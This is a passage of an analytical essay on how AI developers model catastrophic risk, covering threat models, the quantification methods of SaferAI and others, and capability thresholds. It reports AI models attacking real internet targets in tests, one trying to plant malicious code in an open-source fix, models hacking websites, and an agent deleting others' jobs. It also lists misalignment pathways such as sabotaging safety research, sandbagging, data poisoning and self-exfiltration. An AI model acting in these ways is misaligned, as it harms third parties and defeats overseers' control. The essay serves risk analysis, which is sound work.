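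Cohere had a point about the research, since a developer can hardly design safeguards against a danger that nobody has described. But weak research methods don't show that the risk is small. The evidence has also changed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times with internet access and with the models' usual safeguards removed. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets on the internet. Cohere might still reasonably exclude autonomy if its models are much less capable than those tested, but it would need to show that they are.

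### Anthropic and cyberattacks

Those tests also apply to Anthropic's decision to leave cyberattacks out of its main threat models. The July 2026 version of its policy has four: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so a cyberattack on a hospital chain would not qualify even if patients died.

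Anthropic's August 2026 risk report therefore has no chapter, risk rating or threshold for cyberattacks. Yet a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), identifies cyber as the biggest cause of change in the report. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions against real targets in the UK tests. The most serious was an attempt to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. Largely because of these tests, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

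Anthropic therefore counted the cyberattacks that a model carried out on its own initiative, but classed them as misalignment. None of the four threat models covers cyberattacks that people direct, such as the one by criminals in the hospital example, although Anthropic's threat intelligence team studies such cases. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, finds the exclusion odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with them.

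Anthropic does deal with cyber risks outside its threat models. It delayed the wider release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, while a project called Glasswing worked to secure critical software. It has also signed the EU Code, which requires every signatory to assess four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. But it has not publicly set a threshold for cyber capabilities in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one, and according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Mythos Preview, but an outsider could not have predicted that from its list of threat models and can't predict whether it will be as cautious next time.

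An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give terrorist attacks with conventional weapons about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, which would mean hiring experts in terrorism. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* lends this view some support, arguing that terrorists have usually chosen cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable technologies over sophisticated innovations.

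A bombing would kill far fewer people than a pandemic, and a would-be bomber can get help from many other sources, so an AI model may add little risk. Whether conventional attacks belong in a safety framework depends on whether the framework is meant to address the worst harms or the most likely serious ones. Most developers have chosen the worst harms, which is defensible as long as another policy covers the rest.

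### Can a list of pathways be complete?

A developer may overlook a path to harm even within a domain it has chosen to cover. Anthropic addressed this problem in the misalignment chapter of its August 2026 report, where it argued that its threat modelling was sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the argument works.

Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

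- holding back effort across safety research
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- planting hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
- running undetected inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments.

It then divides the total risk into three:

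*total misalignment risk* = *risk through the eight pathways* + *risk through any other pathway* + *risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately*

Most of the chapter is about the eight pathways. The argument that safeguards make them unlikely to lead to catastrophe is separate. The sufficiency claim concerns the middle term. Anthropic considers the risk from pathways outside its list low.

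The LessWrong post calls the argument for this unsatisfying. As its author understands it, Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways and came up with these. That is some evidence, because a careful search by knowledgeable people is more likely to find the important dangers than a casual one. But a reader cannot judge how careful the search was without knowing who took part, which candidates they rejected and whether separate groups arrived at the same list.

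Mowshowitz instead objects that a developer who lists eight dangers and builds defences against each has shown only that it can handle dangers it anticipated. He argues that finding out how it would handle a surprise would require something like a held-out test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to check a model on unfamiliar cases.

New incidents can serve as a rough test of this kind. The attempt to corrupt an open-source project does not fit neatly into any of the eight pathways, because the target was not Anthropic, another AI developer or a government. This suggests that models can behave in dangerous ways that the list would not lead readers to expect. It does not refute Anthropic's claim, which is about catastrophic harm, because the incident caused nothing close to that.

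The scope of the threat model also matters. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes from its definition of misalignment, while Mowshowitz thinks incidental harm deserves more attention. In one incident in the August report, an agent working outside Anthropic's automated monitoring deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that made a similar mistake while controlling something more important could do serious damage without any hostile goal.

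### How developers look for risks they have missed

The EU Code requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names. Developers can do this in several ways, the simplest of which is to search the records of what models have already done. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that in three of these incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this late, and only because events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records on a large scale.

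Monitoring can find unexpected behaviour sooner if the monitors are set up to look for it. Anthropic's automated monitors check for several broad kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and attempts to evade oversight, and for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz proposes another category for behaviour that a monitor cannot explain, which seems sensible and fairly easy to add. A monitor that searches only for listed pathways will miss those the threat model left out, and the lack of alarms will then look like evidence that the list is complete.

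Outside reviewers can also spot omissions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the argument in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) did not account for AI speeding up AI research without fully automating it. A company could still employ many human researchers while advancing at a dangerous pace. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the threshold either by replacing the company's researchers or by contributing to a doubling in the rate of progress.

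### Speculating about harms that have never happened

All these methods depend on something having already gone wrong or on someone having noticed a gap. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to look further ahead. It divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. The aim is to keep moving events from the unimagined category to the imagined one, where analysts can study them.

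Carpenter and colleagues compare frontier AI with medicine. A regulator may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly how much harm it does. With frontier AI, analysts often can't describe the harm, so they can't assign it a probability. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

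A standard model from insurance makes the difficulty precise. If *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from the *i*-th of them, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

An insurer that expected one catastrophe every 50 years, with an average loss of $10 billion, would expect to lose $200 million a year. To calculate this, it needs to know how losses are distributed when a catastrophe occurs, so it needs some idea of what the catastrophe would be. An analyst who relies only on past losses would estimate zero for a type of event that has never occurred.

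Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing risk modelling between separate groups. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. Carpenter and colleagues model this process mathematically and find that, under reasonable assumptions about its cost, it gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone.

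Their model also supports keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, and there is a good psychological reason to do so as well. People tend to find a detailed story more believable, although every added detail can only make it less probable, and the person who wrote the story is poorly placed to correct for that. Carpenter and colleagues still want the scenarios to describe causes and possible safeguards in rich detail. This gives underwriters something to examine. It can also restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because spelling out a vague fear as a chain of events may show that it is implausible.

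Their main precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. They received the location, wind direction and contaminated area, and calculated the cost of property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The exercise shows that companies can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. But the insurers did not estimate the probability of the attack, which for AI is usually more disputed than the size of the loss.

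### Can anyone test an imagined scenario?

One objection is that speculation has no external check. Two groups could imagine different sets of disasters, and no data would settle which set deserved more attention. The Combating Terrorism Center argues similarly that many of the terrorist threats people anticipate from AI remain hypothetical and are based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use. Developers who plan around such scenarios could devote a lot of resources to improbable attacks and neglect ordinary ones.

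Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot eliminate this kind of uncertainty. But even when nobody can test a whole scenario, people may be able to test some of its steps separately. They cite a RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. The exercise provides evidence about one step of an imagined attack, although it dates from 2024 and models have improved a great deal since then. Security teams could test steps of the hospital scenario in the same way, by checking how often the filter blocks such requests and whether the backups work.

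*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center and elsewhere, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

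Publishing predictions is better than publishing scenarios alone, because a falsifiable prediction establishes in advance what finding would count against it, while a scenario's author can later say it was only an illustration. If the first major attack contradicted most of the nine predictions, readers would have good reason to distrust the threat model behind them, and developers could redirect their safeguards.

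This only partly answers the objection. The predictions describe how an attack would happen, so a developer can't use them to work out how likely one is. They also can't be properly tested until there has been an attack, which may mean years without a test if safeguards work. Even then, a single attack would be only one case, and people might disagree about whether it was "major" or how far AI had enabled it.

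A correct prediction is also more informative the more it rules out. A prediction that the attackers will use a widely available model will probably be right whatever the threat model, because most people use widely available models. Predicting that they will fail at a particular step without AI help is more likely to be wrong, and would be more informative if it came true.

Forecasters could test their threat model sooner by also predicting smaller events that should come first if it is correct. Examples include the methods police find in failed plots and the stage of an attack at which criminals most often ask an AI model for help. Developers already collect some of this evidence when they investigate abuse of their models. They could publish their predictions before each investigation period and compare them with the cases they find.

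## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

Besides a threat model, a risk model needs an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is. An analyst can give this estimate in numbers or in words such as "low". The invented example below shows how the numerical approach works.

Criminals try to divert payments from companies. They send an employee a deceptive message, steal a password, reach the payment system and move money out before anyone notices. An AI model makes them better at stealing passwords and avoiding detection, and lets them launch more attacks.

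| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 150 |
| Employee opens the message | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Criminals steal a working password | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| They reach the payment system | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They move the money unnoticed | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 9 |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $45 million |

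As in the phishing calculation, the chance of success is the product of the step probabilities. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such years, is then:

*expected annual loss* = *attacks per year* × *chance of success* × *loss per success*

The expected loss rises 4.5 times, although no single input more than doubles. The higher frequency of attacks multiplies it by 1.5, the higher chance of password theft by another 1.5, and the higher chance of avoiding notice by 2. The companies can also use this breakdown to decide what to fix. If staff training brought the chance of password theft back down to 0.4, the expected loss would fall to $30 million. If better monitoring brought the chance of avoiding notice back down to 0.2, it would fall to $22.5 million.

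### SaferAI's six steps

The hard part is finding defensible numbers to put in the table. SaferAI, the organisation where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has developed a method for this, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, so the analysts keep a small set that is plausible, representative and likely to change with AI.
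2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using incident reports, historical rates and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. So far these have been benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that reached a given level on the benchmark.
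6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches bad figures. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, although the test involved only one reviewer.

The fifth step relies on structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting judgements when there is little data. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make their own estimates, discuss their reasoning as a group, and then revise their estimates individually. Analysts combine the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Asking for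 confidence separately is meant to reduce people's usual tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

To link benchmarks to risk, the analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each task, they ask how likely criminals would be to complete this step of the attack if they had full access to a model and that task were the hardest it could reliably solve. In the payment example, an expert might put the chance of password theft at 45% with a model that solves only the easiest task, 60% with one that solves tasks up to the middle one, and 75% with one that solves them all. A developer whose model solves tasks up to the middle one would use 60%.

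The 60% is still a judgement, since the benchmark did not measure password theft. The method also assumes that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true. But once experts have made the mapping, analysts can apply it to new models without consulting the experts again.

### Combining the estimates

SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark score has arrows leading to the steps it affects. If an attack needs every step from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and *B* is the benchmark score, the chance of success is:

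*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁ | *B*) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *B*)

The vertical bar means "given". Experts estimate the chance of completing each step given that the attackers have completed the one before it. If either of two independent methods would be enough, the network calculates the chance of success as *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*), where *A* and *B* now stand for the two methods. If a deceptive message works 30% of the time and a software flaw works 20% of the time, attackers who try both get in 44% of the time.

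Because the experts give ranges, SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the total loss and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain that total is. In each round, the computer takes all its values from one expert's answers, so that if an expert is pessimistic about several steps, those pessimistic estimates are used together.

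Ranges can change the answer as well as blur it. Suppose an expert gives these invented ranges for the payment attacks with AI:

| Quantity | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 150 | 260 |
| Chance of stealing a password | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of avoiding notice | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million |

If every quantity took its lowest value, the expected loss would be $4 million, and if every one took its highest, $624 million. Both are very unlikely. For quantities that have no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a distribution called PERT, whose average is:

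*average* = (*lowest* + 4 × *best guess* + *highest*) / 6

This gives an average of 160 attacks and a loss of $7 million per successful attack. The two probabilities still average 0.6 and 0.4 because their ranges are symmetrical. The expected loss is therefore 160 × 0.06 × $7 million, or about $67 million, which is roughly 50% more than the original $45 million even though every best guess is the same. If the four quantities vary independently, about 90% of simulated results fall between roughly $25 million and $135 million. We can therefore be much more confident that AI raises the loss above $10 million than we can be in any particular figure for the new loss.

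### When steps are correlated

Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer if the same factor affects several steps. Suppose half of the criminals in the example are skilled. They steal a password 90% of the time and avoid notice 70% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% and 10% of the time. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.24. But the chance of managing both is (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.33, because the criminals who get past the password step are mostly the skilled ones. This makes the expected loss about $62 million instead of $45 million.

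SaferAI's way of asking the question partly solves this. An expert who considers only the criminals who have already stolen a password should estimate their chance of avoiding notice at 55%, and 0.6 × 0.55 gives the correct 0.33. But experts may forget the condition and give the overall average of 40%.

Errors can also be correlated. If a benchmark understates how useful a model is to criminals, experts may underestimate the probability of several steps at once. If the probabilities are 0.8 for password theft and 0.6 for avoiding notice, the estimate doubles from $45 million to $90 million. A simulation that draws the two probabilities independently will rarely pair such high values, so it will understate the likelihood of the worst outcomes.

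*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat the quantities in them as independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it. But modelling every correlation takes a lot of work, since five quantities have ten pairs and ten have forty-five. Each correlation is also another uncertain number to estimate, which is a good argument for keeping risk models small.

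### What SaferAI's nine cyber models found

SaferAI has applied its method most thoroughly to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. It measures AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

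Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine risk models, a ransomware attack on a small business. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked each expert for about 50 estimates (ten quantities at five levels of AI capability) and then ran a second round. For the other eight risk models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

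In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected harm, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected harm was significantly higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the harm. Claude explained that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. As the payment example showed, a lopsided range raises the average, so making the range symmetrical lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The method therefore probably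 accounts for at least part of the apparent reductions.

For the ransomware model, Claude's estimates could be compared directly with those of the human experts. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than Claude's, in places more than ten times as large. Either the other eight models understate the effect of AI or the nine experts overstated it, and there is no record of actual harm to show which is true.

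The risk models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Other simplifications, such as leaving out entirely new kinds of attack, lower them. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and regard comparisons between scenarios and steps as more useful.

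### "Low" or one in a thousand?

Many risk assessments express their conclusion in words rather than numbers. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", readers could tell that the risk had gone up, but not whether it had doubled or increased a hundredfold. Verbal predictions are also hard to prove wrong. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks. If an analyst instead predicts ten times the damage and annual statistics barely change, the analyst clearly has to review the model.

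| Estimate | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| "The risk of payment fraud is high" | Nothing definite, until someone defines "high" |
| "About nine attacks will succeed next year" | A year with two or fewer successes |
| "The annual risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand" | Evidence that a step is much easier or harder than the analyst assumed |

If the estimated average of nine successful attacks a year were right and attacks succeeded independently, two or fewer would succeed in fewer than 1% of years. A year with so few successes would give the analyst good reason to abandon the estimate.

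An estimate of catastrophe risk is much harder to refute by waiting to see what happens. If the annual risk is one in a thousand, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99%. If it is one in a hundred, the chance is still about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for one estimate over the other, and by then the AI models would have changed many times. A numerical estimate is still better than a verbal one, because critics can test the steps behind it. SaferAI hopes to test such steps by publishing predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI.

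Developers can also combine words with numbers. The UK's National Risk Register, which covers threats from pandemics to cyberattacks, uses standard scores to place each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI, by Wisakanto and others, that uses broad bands for likelihood and severity. A developer that can't defend an estimate of 0.3% may be able to defend a range of one in a thousand to one in a hundred. For new and poorly understood risks, a band like this is probably the most honest estimate, and evidence can still show that the risk is outside it.

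### What nuclear power and aviation add to probabilities

Nuclear engineers faced similar problems. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The Commission also uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear plants, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this as a precedent for doing the same for AI.

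The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. For a single aircraft flying continuously, that is once in about 114,000 years. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from what they know about its parts.

Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in specified situations, however unlikely. Nuclear engineers, for example, must show that a reactor would survive certain accidents even if one of its safety components failed at the same time. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of such a requirement.

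The two approaches compensate for each other's weaknesses. Underestimating the probability of a fault matters less if the plant can survive it. Fixed requirements cover only the situations their writers thought of, and a probabilistic study may find a dangerous combination of small failures that the writers missed.

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to use both, but fixed requirements are difficult to meet with current models. An engineer can usually explain what each part of a reactor does because someone designed it to do that. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers that automated training has adjusted, so its developers have no blueprint from which to prove that it will never help with a weapon.

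Testing can't fully replace such a proof. Suppose a model refuses all 10,000 dangerous requests in a test. If these were a random sample of the dangerous requests it will receive, its developer could be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 0.03% of them. That could still mean up to about 300 harmful answers per million requests. Real attackers also look for requests that work rather than sending random ones.

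A developer can make firmer guarantees about the conventional systems around a model than about the model itself, for example that the model has no network connection during a test. Touzet and colleagues call for research into model components that engineers can verify mathematically and mechanisms they can interpret. Until that research succeeds, AI developers have to rely on probabilistic estimates more than nuclear or aviation engineers do, and they have much less experience making them.

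### Are the numbers worth having?

The most common objection to quantifying risk is that the numbers look more precise than they are. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to figures even when their accuracy is doubtful. Jackson and colleagues add that a more detailed model can make this worse if its extra inputs are poorly grounded.

This objection is weak when analysts use numbers to set priorities, but strong when a developer uses a single figure to justify releasing a model. In the payment example, monitoring reduces the loss more than training does whether each success costs $2 million or $20 million, because that figure multiplies both results equally. The companies can therefore act on the comparison without knowing the total. But if a developer had promised to keep the expected loss below $50 million, it could not tell whether it had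 kept that promise, because reasonable versions of the same calculation gave $45 million, $62 million and $67 million.

Another objection is that the data are too poor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of $500 billion a year for global losses from cybercrime without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. An analyst who treated reported losses as the total could underestimate the harm by a factor of 30. The baseline will also get harder to measure as criminals adopt AI, because fewer attacks will be carried out without it.

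For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any figure, though they found the method useful for identifying which evidence was missing. This is better than producing a number only because one is required. But a developer that decides to release a model is judging its biological risk even if it gives no number, so it should at least publish the steps it could not estimate and explain why it went ahead.

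Experts can also be biased, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well. In the ransomware study, experts whose estimates were far from the group's should have given wider ranges because they were more likely to be wrong, but some barely widened theirs. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries how probable different levels of harm were over five years. A panel that large can average out individual mistakes, but not a mistake that most members share.

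Using AI models as experts is much cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular, because the models making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A model might also have an incentive to distort its estimates if it could detect how they would be used. For now, AI estimates seem best suited to identifying the quantities that matter most, so that human experts can focus on those.

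Heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the total harm, are a more serious problem. Suppose one successful payment attack in a thousand spreads through the banking system and costs $10 billion instead of $5 million. The average loss per success triples to about $15 million, and the expected annual loss rises from $45 million to about $135 million. With nine successes a year, such an attack would occur less than once a century, so experts who think about typical attacks will probably leave it out of their estimates, and records of past losses may not include one.

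SaferAI acknowledges that its method probably underestimates risk in such cases, because it asks experts how uncertain they are about the average rather than how bad the worst cases could be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. They also suggest reporting the chance that harm exceeds a given level, much as Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Separate modelling makes the extreme case visible, but its probability is still hard to estimate, since the figure of one in a thousand would be little more than a guess.

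A risk total that covers only selected scenarios leaves out the harm from the others. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on risk. A developer can use a lower bound to conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

The workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models rather than one. Weather forecasters already combine models, giving more weight to those with a better record. AI risk models have no comparable record, but checking them against each other is still useful. If two teams working separately reach very different estimates of total risk, they can trace the difference to particular assumptions and look for evidence on those. If they agree, readers can be somewhat more confident in the estimate, provided the teams did not rely on the same experts and benchmarks.

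## Capability thresholds and the risk a developer will accept

A risk estimate can settle a decision only if the developer has already set a limit on the risk it will accept. Most developers have not published such a limit. They name capabilities at which they will strengthen their safeguards, and readers have to infer how much risk they would accept.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. Developers can measure compute easily, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and a large model may have only harmless abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and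 Anderljung, 2024) recommends compute only as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such a capability is more directly linked to harm than computing power is, and testers can check for it. But the threshold leaves out who will have access to the model and how they will use it.

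With an outcome-based threshold, as in Meta's 2025 framework, a developer first identifies an outcome it considers intolerable and the scenarios that could lead to it. It then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

A risk threshold expresses risk tolerance as a limit on the risk itself, which an analyst can compare with an estimate of that risk. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a model may add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

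Most developers chose capability thresholds because they can measure capabilities but cannot yet estimate risk reliably. They lack the accident records and the understanding of failures that let aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict risk threshold would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define a risk threshold first, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. A company that decides in advance how much risk is acceptable will find it harder to talk itself into accepting more when a profitable model is ready. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently across different dangers. The recommendation seems right, because without a risk threshold nobody can tell whether a capability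 threshold is in the right place.

### From a tolerance to a decision

A credible threshold needs six things. The phishing calculation from earlier, in which the risk is the chance that criminals adapt the model, times the chance that defences miss the attack, times the chance that a missed attack disables the grid, can supply all of them:

1. **A risk tolerance.** The developer accepts a risk of at most two in a thousand.
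2. **A capability threshold.** Stronger safeguards become necessary when the model writes messages so convincing that defences would miss 30% of attacks.
3. **A safeguard threshold.** Filters and account checks must cut the chance of criminals adapting the model from 50% to 10%.
4. **A reason why the pair works.** Even if defences missed every attack, the risk would be 0.1 × 1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.
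5. **A safety margin.** Without the new safeguards, the risk would exceed the tolerance only if defences missed more than 40% of attacks. Acting at 30% leaves room for tests that underestimate the model.
6. **A consequence.** If testers find that criminals could still adapt the model 25% of the time, the risk could reach 2.5 in a thousand, so the developer withholds the model until it has improved the filters.

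Published frameworks usually contain the second and third items. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes them as working in sequence. A model crosses a capability threshold, and the developer then decides whether its safeguards are good enough to continue. This way, a company does not have to pay for safeguards years before they are useful, but still knows in advance when it will need them.

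Developers leave out the fourth item most often, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. If a company built excellent filters against phishing but criminals stole the model, both thresholds would look strict and the risk would hardly change.

Margins have also proved difficult to set. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, because its methods could not predict one confidently. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much a model's results would improve with further development. The change was honest about the science, but outsiders can't check an informal estimate that the company keeps to itself, as they could a sixfold buffer.

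### How much harm, and how likely?

Two developers have put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's 2025 framework focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above xAI's figure for deaths and below OpenAI's. For comparison, the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage.

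These figures give only the severity part of a risk tolerance, because neither company stated the highest probability of such an event that it would accept. xAI referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two people could both endorse that wording even if one thought a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death was trivial and the other would object to a one-in-a-million chance.

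Other industries are more explicit about the risk they accept. In British nuclear power, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues argue that an equivalent for AI is hard to agree on, even apart from the poor data, because someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide, and the Frontier Model Forum also considers it a matter for public debate. So far, though, lawmakers have left companies to set the figure.

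xAI did publish one numerical criterion for deployment: its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This is a safeguard threshold, and a reader can check whether xAI has met it. It says little about risk, however, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer may not be enough to build a weapon, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. xAI would need a threat model to explain why one in 20 is safe and one in ten is not.

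### Five developers' thresholds

| Framework | What triggers action | What safeguards must achieve | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No deployment at High; Critical also requires safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" | Recommended security and deployment measures | Response may depend on what other developers do |
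| Meta, 2025 | Capabilities "essential to enabling" a threat scenario | Reduce the risk to "Moderate" for the planned type of release | No release at "High"; development stops at "Critical" |
| xAI, 2025 | Requests that could contribute to mass harm | Fewer than one in 20 restricted queries answered | No deployment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (known weapons) | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training | Protection at least as strong as at present | Company would "strongly consider" a pause |

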